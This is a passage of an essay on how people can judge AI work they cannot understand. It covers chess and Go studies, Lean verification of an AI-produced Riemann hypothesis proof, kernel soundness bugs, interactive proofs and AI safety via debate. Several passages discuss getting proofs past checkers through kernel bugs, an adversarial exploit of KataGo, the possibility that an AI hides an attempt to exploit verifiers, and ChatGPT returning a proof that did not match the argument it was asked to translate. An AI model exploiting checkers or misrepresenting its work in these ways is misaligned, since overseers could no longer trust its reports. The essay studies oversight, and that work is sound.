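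This is encouraging for such a short course, but the study was small and had no comparison group. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. The concepts were also fairly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which a pawn could chase it away, because the pawn's advance would weaken the cover around Black's king and make a later queen sacrifice possible. Grandmasters know about weakened kings and queen sacrifices, and only the way AlphaZero combined them seemed new. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. A champion therefore already has most of the prerequisites, which may not be true of a judge in another field.

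Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became available to players over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used another superhuman program, KataGo, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. The quality of play changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply.

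Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the difference was about 0.1 points.

The players seem to have learned something they could apply for themselves, rather than just memorising the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position new to the records. The study can't show exactly what the players learned, or that AlphaGo caused all of the improvement, but it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden change. Professionals had failed for decades to find improvements that they learned within a few years of having a program to study, so premise 4 looks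 false for ideas of this kind.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they learned. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for the concepts of AI systems. Calling something in a model "sentiment", for instance, encourages people to assume it matches the human idea, while a new word reminds them that it may not. People can also combine a new word with others, as they combine "house" and "boat".

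Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may always be able to replace a new word, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. That seems right, though it concerns the effort of using a concept after learning it. They also acknowledge that people don't learn what a new word means just from hearing it, and add that a useful new word has to refer to something the learner can understand.

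Their experiments give a language model a new word by training only the list of numbers that represents it. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In both cases, the model learned a human concept. A judge needs to learn concepts from the model, so they also trained a word for what the model itself rates as a good answer, which they could use to see what sort of answers it rates highly.

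In a follow-up the same year, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation is honest, but some explanations that passed contained words with no apparent connection to the concept. Evidently, an explanation can work for the model without teaching a person anything.

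### Learning enough to judge

A judge may not need to learn as much as these players did. In Goldman and Kearns's model, a judge can check a rule with the same examples that teach it. Suppose she already knows that the marks continue to the end once they begin, and a producer reports that they begin at point 618. She can confirm this by looking at points 617 and 618, without trusting the producer about either. Finding the starting point took about ten questions.

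The chess study is less reassuring. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, grandmasters praised ideas they had missed, which suggests that they could follow more than they could invent. But they knew that the moves came from a stronger player. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that in the final puzzles they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. One player rejected a pawn advance because of a rook move in reply, but AlphaZero had calculated that the rook would be badly placed. These players thought of the right move but misjudged it. The most useful experiment for premise 4 would ask people to tell sound new ideas from unsound ones, and neither the chess study nor the Go study did this.

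Rejecting work can take less learning than accepting it. To reject Mochizuki's proof, Scholze and Stix needed to understand one corollary and what led up to it, whereas someone who vouches for the proof has to vouch for every step. But a critic must still understand the disputed step properly, and Mochizuki denies that Scholze and Stix did.

A judge who learns from the producer may not be able to judge independently. Suppose the judge of the 1,000 points believes that the marks continue to the end only because the producer told her so. If they really stop at point 900, she will still find what the producer predicted when she checks points 617 and 618, and she will accept a false claim. Correct examples never rule out the true rule, but that doesn't protect her if the producer supplied her list of possible rules and left the true one out.

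Jackson and Tomkins's *A Computational Model of Teaching* extends the model by letting the teacher supply a little "trusted information" as well as examples. Goldman and Kearns show why a learner may need it. For one family of logical formulas, she has to know the number of terms in advance, because examples can force her to add another term but cannot stop her from adding too many. A judge should try to get such information from someone other than the producer.

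The game studies did not test whether players could judge positions independently of the program they learned from. Schut and colleagues counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a player who picked up one of AlphaZero's mistakes would have scored as having improved. Even very strong programs make mistakes. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo by exploiting its misreading of stones that form a ring, and a strong amateur copied the trick. Someone who had learned to assess such positions only from KataGo might well have misread them too.

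A judge can protect herself by choosing her own test cases and by learning from a second teacher who would gain from exposing the first. She also needs a way to show that she has learned the concept without having to agree with her teacher. Scholze and Stix heard the theory from its inventor and still rejected the proof. If their rejection is taken as evidence that they failed to understand, then no judge taught by the producer could remain unconvinced and still count as competent.

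## Can a proof be accepted before anyone understands it?

A judge may be able to check a formal proof without learning anything from its producer. The proof's steps are small enough for a program to check, and the program applies the same rules whatever the proof is about. If the program works as intended, premise 2 is false for formal proofs, because a judge can tell that a proof is good without understanding why.

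Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 only as Lean code, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Soon afterwards, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

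In his announcement, Alpöge put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages, still too many for anyone to read in a day. Even Alpöge, who guided the search, had not mastered much of the mathematics in the result.

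### What Lean checks

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She writes the statement: if m = 2a and n = 2b for whole numbers a and b, then m + n = 2c for some whole number c. To prove it, she gives c = a + b and tells Lean to do the algebra. Lean turns these instructions into a longer argument in which every step applies a basic rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. If she had given c = a − b, the algebra would have failed, and she would have had no argument that the kernel would accept.

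The kernel applies the same check to every proof, whoever wrote it. The software that expands a user's instructions into steps might contain mistakes, or an AI system might be trying to deceive the user, but the finished steps still have to pass that check. So a judge has to trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved, but she can ignore the argument and the software that expanded it.

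The judge can also ignore any new concept used in the proof unless it appears in the statement being proved. The producer has to define each new concept in terms that Lean already has, so anyone could in principle replace the new word with its definition throughout the proof. A good definition may make a proof far shorter or easier to find, but it cannot make a false statement provable.

Until recently, few judges could have demanded a formal proof, because producing one took so much work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has greatly reduced this work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its system had generated in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for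 the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. Judges can now demand formal proofs without asking for years of work, which makes a good deal of mathematics easier to judge.

### Buzzard's four questions

Code that Lean accepts can still fail to prove what its author claims. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged Alpöge's proof by four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Buzzard had written for his blog, Xena, eight days before the release.

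Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the informal one. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance but is false. The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It fails because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

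The false version compiles because Lean lets people write false statements. But a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the mistake.

A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to make a, b and c positive, but writes that for any such a, b and c there is *some* n of at least 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. This is true and takes only a few lines to prove. If a³ + b³ = c³, then a and b are both smaller than c, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c(a³ + b³), which is c⁴. So the equation cannot hold for both n = 3 and n = 4. The kernel would accept this proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

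The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces it in full. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. According to the statement, if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Mathlib has to assign it one, since functions in Lean have a value everywhere. A judge needs to know some number theory and some Lean to see that this exception is harmless.

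Buzzard's next question is whether the code compiles, which can be hard to check. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of Alpöge's proof without an error, and dozens of other people reported the same result.

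The code must also prove the statement it appears to prove. A producer could keep the familiar wording but change a definition behind it, or add the desired result to the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. The community wrote the statement in a separate file that used Mathlib but none of Alpöge's own code. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in that file.

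### Bugs in the kernel

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. A proof had done so a few months earlier. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, that Lean's kernel accepted because it had failed to check part of a complicated definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan used the same bug to write a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

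Users of Lean often run a second kernel, written by someone else, as a safeguard. In this case an outdated version of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug. Two kernels that each accept one bad proof in a thousand would both accept only one in a million if their failures were independent and the producer was not searching for a proof that would get past both. A third checker, lean4lean, took its treatment of such definitions from the official kernel and so had the same bug. Several checkers are much less useful if they share code, just as fifty readers are if they all lack the same concept.

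Lean's developers responded with a kernel called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it could accept a contradiction only if set theory were itself inconsistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges that the proof does not cover mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. The developers therefore translated con-leche into a second programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. An error in one language's compiler is unlikely to be in the other's as well.

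Some trust is still necessary. Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. Claude wrote con-leche and the consistency proof, under close human supervision, and also helped to produce the Riemann proof. A very suspicious judge might therefore give more weight to nanoda. Sutherland ran its current version on the whole Riemann proof, and it accepted the proof, as did the official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers.

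A false proof could get past all of these checks only through an unlikely coincidence of bugs or a remarkably capable saboteur. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring for now, but a system capable of hiding such an attempt might be hard to catch. The better protection is that anyone can rerun the checks. Sutherland published the exported proof with his results, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

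Alpöge had worked with Claude for months to produce the proof, but con-leche checked the exported proof in a little over three minutes on a machine running 64 threads.

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months, but within about eight hours several people using AI models had reported problems in it. Readers could follow much more of Masullo's argument than of Alpöge's, but it gave them less reason to believe the hypothesis.

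It is less clear that the Riemann proof rests on a concept that no human had. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that Terence Tao said in March 2026 that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador, who is not a mathematician, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics as far as mathematicians can yet tell. But the certifying statement refers to new ideas, and a surprising combination of old methods might count as one. Nobody had to settle this before accepting the proof, because the kernels would have performed the same checks even if the proof's central idea had been completely alien. The case therefore counts against premise 2 whether or not it satisfies premise 1.

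### Who checks the statement?

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because mathematicians had studied the zeta function since the nineteenth century and had already defined it in Lean. For some other theorems, people would have to check thousands of lines of code just to know what the theorem is. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines in addition to Mathlib.

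The classification of finite simple groups poses a similar problem. Groups describe symmetries, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are of whole numbers. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof. The theorem's statement in that proof relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard writes in the Xena post that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

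A successful proof can rule out mistakes in the definitions that make the theorem false, but someone still has to look for mistakes that make it weaker. Suppose the definition meant to describe the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake. The Monster would then be missing from the list of finite simple groups, the classification would be false as stated, and no proof of it could pass a sound kernel. But if a definition was too broad and covered groups it should have excluded, every finite simple group would still be on the list. The theorem would still be true, and it might be much easier to prove.

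A judge can do part of this by testing the definitions. For example, mathematicians know how many elements each sporadic group has, so she could ask for a formal proof that each definition gives the right number. She could also ask a second team to write the definitions independently, then ask for a proof that the two versions agree. But she has to know enough group theory to choose the tests. Otherwise she would rely on the producer or someone else to tell her what the theorem is.

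Sometimes the code does not even state the theorem readers care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 of these, or about one in eight, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have assumed that it proved the main result.

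All these statements use concepts that people already have. Suppose an AI system defines a new kind of object and proves that every such object has some property. A judge could run the kernel and confirm the proof, but she would not know what the system had proved until she understood the definition. She could replace the new term with older ones, but the result might be too long for her to follow. She might do better to ask the system to prove a theorem she can already state, and let it use the new objects in the proof. This works only if the new objects help answer a question that people already had, and some of the most valuable new ideas may raise questions that nobody had thought of.

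### A Lean proof may not match the paper

People who want to know why a theorem is true will usually read a paper rather than the Lean code. When an AI system has produced both, the code does not always verify the argument in the paper, although readers may assume that it does. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give several examples of such mismatches in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*.

Their simplest example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" containing an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the false claim that both factors are nonnegative (x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1). They asked it to translate this argument into Lean. ChatGPT instead found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof based on that. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that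 the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the Lean proof released with it. Both are meant to prove that solutions can break down after a finite time. At one point the paper bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code requires m + 5, which makes it weaker, and the code reaches it by a slightly different calculation. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they object that the code gives no assurance about the paper's argument.

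They also prove that no program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose into Lean, because it would have to resolve every possible ambiguity in the prose. Like the halting problem, this is a result about all possible cases, so it doesn't imply that a competent person would have trouble translating an ordinary paper. But it suggests that no program will ever be able to certify every match between a paper and its code the way a kernel can certify a proof.

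A formal proof protects a judge from accepting a false theorem, but not a false explanation of a true one. This matters if she wants to learn from the producer. Suppose a system proves a theorem in Lean and then writes a clear, persuasive paper containing a subtle mistake. She might be right to accept the theorem but still misunderstand why it is true, and she might then use that mistaken idea elsewhere.

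### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

Some philosophers and mathematicians think that accepting a theorem only because a kernel has checked its proof misses the purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because they give people reasons, independent of testimony, to believe a theorem. In principle, anyone with enough training can check an intelligible proof for herself. For most of history, finding a proof also meant grasping the ideas that make the theorem true. On this view, a proof that nobody can follow lacks the feature that made mathematicians value proofs.

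Few mathematicians have checked Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the rest believe the theorem because they trust those who have. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians rely on each other outside their own specialities, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Somebody who runs nanoda on the Riemann proof relies less on testimony to believe it than most people do to believe Fermat's Last Theorem. She still relies on the people who wrote the kernel, but she can examine the kernel herself, and it is far shorter than the proof.

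Thomas Hales puts more weight on reliability. He values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His proof of the Kepler conjecture gave him good reason to care about this. After he announced it in 1998, a panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but could not check all of the computer calculations. He then led a project that produced a formal proof, which gave the definite answer that the referees could not.

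Tao wants proofs explained and digested as well as verified. He thinks mathematicians should give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for this later work, which ends when textbooks present the proof in its most natural form. He would treat even a formally verified proof as incomplete if no human could properly explain it. His rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Alpöge's proof would have failed this test on the day of its release.

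Tao also warns that a readable text may not be enough. People writing up a proof tend to leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show the reader where to slow down. An AI system may present the routine steps and the hard ones equally smoothly, which would make the proof easy to read but hard to learn from. This weakens the hope that an AI could simply write a good textbook for its judges, although it could presumably learn to point out the hard parts if people asked for that.

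These positions differ mainly on what mathematicians should value and reward. Hales could also want proofs explained, and Tao accepts that a formally verified proof is correct. De Toffoli and Duede could accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true while denying that Alpöge's code should be called a "proof". Hales's standard seems right for a judge who only has to decide whether a theorem is true. Refusing to believe the Riemann hypothesis until somebody can explain it would mean ignoring better evidence than most theorems have.

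### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Whether a judge also needs to know why a theorem is true depends on what she wants to do with it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime. The test is guaranteed to be right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis holds for a family of functions related to the zeta function. Alpöge's code includes a proof of that generalised form. Anyone who uses Miller's test can now rely on the guarantee knowing only that the generalised hypothesis is true.

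Other decisions require more than knowing that a proof is correct. A mathematician may want to know whether the same method would solve a related problem, or which step could be adapted for other uses. A funding body may want to know whether the proof opens up a new field or is a dead end. The kernel's result doesn't settle these questions, because it is the same for a proof with fertile ideas as for a long and pointless calculation.

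Mathematicians began trying to understand the Riemann proof as soon as they had accepted it. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, records that volunteers had cut the original 17.5 million lines by about a fifth within a week. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a compact edition that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. So almost all of the original length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the ideas. Dehaye, a mathematician who has worked on the zeta function, still did not find the new proof elegant. He also noted that the readable edition had hardly shrunk in the two days after its release.

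Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, used several AI systems to draft a guide for human readers. By 22 November, after two days' work, it had reached 265 pages. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. This is quick progress, and it may well lead to a full explanation before long. But although the proof had been confirmed correct in one day, nobody yet knew how long it would take to explain why it was correct.

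When work has an exact specification, then, a judge can often accept it without knowing why it is correct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If that is right, AI systems may surpass people soonest on work that people can still check, because a reliable test that lets a judge accept work also gives developers something to train on. Their other abilities may not advance at the same rate, and a judge used to trusting verified proofs might also trust the same system's advice and plans, even though the kernel provides no evidence about them.

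Even in mathematics, someone has to decide which theorem to ask for. Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) that people cannot just ask for the answers they need and leave the understanding to others, because without understanding they may not know what they need. This seems too strong as a general rule, since Miller's test needs only a true hypothesis, but it is a fair warning about specifications. An engineer might ask for a proof that a bridge design can carry a certain steady load, receive a valid one, and never think to ask about the rhythmic force of people walking in step. She would need the concept of resonance to ask for the right theorem, even though she could check the proof without it.

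## Do interactive proofs show that checking needs no insight?

Suppose a judge is completely colour-blind, and a producer tells her that two balls, which look identical to her, are red and green. She holds one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and uses a hidden coin toss to decide whether to swap them. She then shows him the balls and asks whether she swapped them. If he can see a difference, he will always be right. If the balls are identical, he has to guess, and his chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Mathew (2011) gives a version of this test with apples, and Kreiker (2010), in *Complexity Theory*, gives one with a blind judge and two socks.

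After 20 right answers, the judge has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but she still has no idea what colour is. Premise 2 is therefore false here, since she can tell that the claim is true without seeing why. She doesn't have to trust the producer, as long as he can't see behind her back.

However, she has confirmed only that the producer can tell the balls apart, not that they are red and green, as he said. He could be relying on a scratch. If they had used apples instead, and he had said that the red one was ripe and the green one was not, 20 right answers would give her no reason to believe him. The test also works only because she can already state what she is testing. She knows what it means for two things to differ, even though she cannot see this difference.

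Mathew uses the apples to introduce a problem about graphs, which are sets of dots joined by lines. Two graphs match if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. A producer can prove that two graphs match by giving the relabelling, but nobody knows how to write a short proof for every pair that does not match. The judge can instead pick one of the graphs at random, shuffle its labels and ask the producer which graph she started with. If the graphs match, the shuffled copy does not show him which one she picked.

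### The sum-check protocol

Both tests are interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover she does not trust. An interactive proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover will convince the verifier of a true claim with high probability. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, can convince her of a false claim with more than a small probability. She can make the probability of a mistake as small as she likes by repeating the test.

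The sum-check protocol applies this idea to arithmetic. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of

g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1

over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the true sum is 9. The verifier could easily add four numbers herself, but the protocol lets her avoid this. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts.

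1. The prover adds up the two values of y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 5x + 2.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, and checks that 2 + 7 = 9. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 10, which gives 52.
3. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52. He sends g(10, y), which is 10y + 21.
4. The verifier checks that 21 + 31 = 52. She picks a random y, say 7, which gives 91.
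5. She calculates g(10, 7) for herself. It is 70 + 20 + 1 = 91, so she accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. He cannot send 5x + 2, because it would fail the first check, so he sends 6x + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. This line meets the true one only at x = 0. When the verifier picks x = 10, he has to defend the value 62 instead of the true 52, so he must lie again. He might send 20y + 21, since 21 + 41 = 62. At y = 7 this gives 161, or 60 modulo 101, but g(10, 7) is 91, so the verifier rejects the claim.

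Two different lines meet at no more than one of the 101 possible values. The prover therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of avoiding detection in each round, and the verifier accepts a false sum after both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

With 100 variables instead of two, the sum would have 2^100 terms, far too many for anyone to add, but the protocol would take only 100 rounds. If the verifier replaced 101 with a prime above a billion, and g was still a straight line in each variable, the verifier would accept a false sum less than once in ten million attempts.

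### What a weak judge can check

In 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan applied this method to very hard counting problems. Adi Shamir soon extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast verifier can check answers by questioning a prover. PSPACE, which limits memory in the way that P limits time, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

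PSPACE includes the question of who wins a chess-like game on a board of any size, if the number of moves is reasonably limited. A judge who could never search all the lines of play could still question a prover who had, and she would almost certainly catch him if he named the wrong winner. She could learn that White can force a win without learning anything about how. The prover's messages would be polynomials, which a judge who had never heard of a pin or a fork could check as well as a grandmaster could.

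Shamir's protocol is a strong counterexample to the idea that checking always requires the producer's insight, but its practical use is limited because the prover may need an enormous amount of time. Later researchers found protocols for delegating ordinary computations, in which the prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier does much less.

Designing the protocol still took insight. Someone had to think of replacing a yes-or-no problem with polynomials, which a verifier can test at random points. But that insight is about checking rather than chess, and every later judge can use it on every problem in the class. To understand why sum-check is sound, a judge needs to know little more than that two different lines meet at most once.

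The more serious restriction is that someone has to write the claim as algebra. This is possible for the rules of chess, but nobody knows how to do it for the claim that a contract protects a client or that a treatment is worth its side effects.

### When the answers come from a person

Suppose a contract has four clauses, numbered (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Let g(x, y) be 1 if a lawyer would approve clause (x, y) and 0 otherwise, so that the sum of g is the number of clauses the lawyer would approve. The sum-check protocol would end with the verifier needing a value such as g(10, 7), but the contract has no clause (10, 7). The verifier could extend g to other numbers by algebra, but calculating g(10, 7) that way would require the lawyer's opinion of all four clauses, and with those opinions the verifier could count the approved clauses without the protocol.

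Complexity theorists model the lawyer as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed in 1988 that, with a suitable oracle, interactive proofs do not cover all of PSPACE. Richard Chang and colleagues later showed that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every oracle that gives random answers. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) conclude that the main theorems about interactive proofs do not apply when the feedback comes from human judgement. These theorems therefore can't show that a human judge needs no insight, because they hold only when the check doesn't depend on her opinion.

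Weaker results still hold for some computations that use an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can efficiently check every such computation. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier may have to check them all. But Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier has to check on the order of a hundred, up to some technical factors, even if the computation used a million.

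Chen and colleagues use a legal contract as an example of work that is too long to read. But contracts may not be robust, since a single bad clause can ruin one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgements more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless mistakes, but much less with mistakes that people share because they all lack a concept.

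### Adding an opponent

The other way to include a human is to add a second prover. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose one system, Alice, claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She also has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the other system, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check herself.

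Now suppose Alice claims that a lawyer would approve 78,499 of a contract's million clauses. The debate goes the same way, but ends with the lawyer judging one clause that is actually in the contract. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly, and Chen and colleagues note that this remains true with an oracle.

In return, the judge gives up some protection. An interactive proof is sound against any prover, but a debate works only if Bob can find Alice's lie and wants to expose it. Irving and colleagues rest their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that people will have to test this in each setting. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that the theorem shows the answer would be right if both debaters played optimally, which does not mean that a human could verify it.

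Irving and colleagues also consider judges who lack the concepts in an argument. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow the dispute to one step: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that the conclusion follows. By the same reasoning, if the guest of honour is the mayor's oldest friend, there is only one mayor, and a person has only one oldest friend, then there is only one guest of honour.

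A judge can follow the logic of a step without having its concepts, at least if the debaters agree about the premises. Irving and colleagues doubt that this will be enough in general, because people often use complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. An experienced doctor might say that a patient "looks septic". If the debate depends on whether the patient looks septic, a judge who has never seen a septic patient can't settle it by checking the logic.

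The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" does not test whether a judge can check work that uses concepts it lacks. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters with access to the whole image each named a digit, and one of them had to lie. They then took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. This is a large improvement, but the judge had already learned to recognise every digit and lacked only information about the image.

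Some researchers hope that debate will teach the judge what she lacks. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the goal as a situation in which "the human fully understood why that answer is correct". This hope assumes that premise 2 is true and premise 4 is false. The goal is more demanding than the one in the debate about primes, where the judge never needs to understand how anyone counted them.

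### Breaking an argument into parts

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly-efficient" debate to remove this assumption. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the work is.

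People often disagree, so in another version Alice predicts their answers. Suppose she is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she must leave out any with clear flaws. She excludes one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree it is flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks some raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins. This version saves the most work when small changes in the raters' answers could not add up to a large change in the conclusion.

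These protocols assume that people could check the whole argument given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation and acknowledge that a very powerful AI system might do work that can't be written out at a manageable length in a form people could verify.

New concepts are one way this could happen. Suppose an AI system defines a series of 40 concepts, each using the previous one twice. A sentence about the last concept is short, but replacing every term with its definition would turn that one term into more than a trillion basic terms, which Alice could never write out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, discusses this kind of gap between the form in which an AI system does its work and the form that people can judge.

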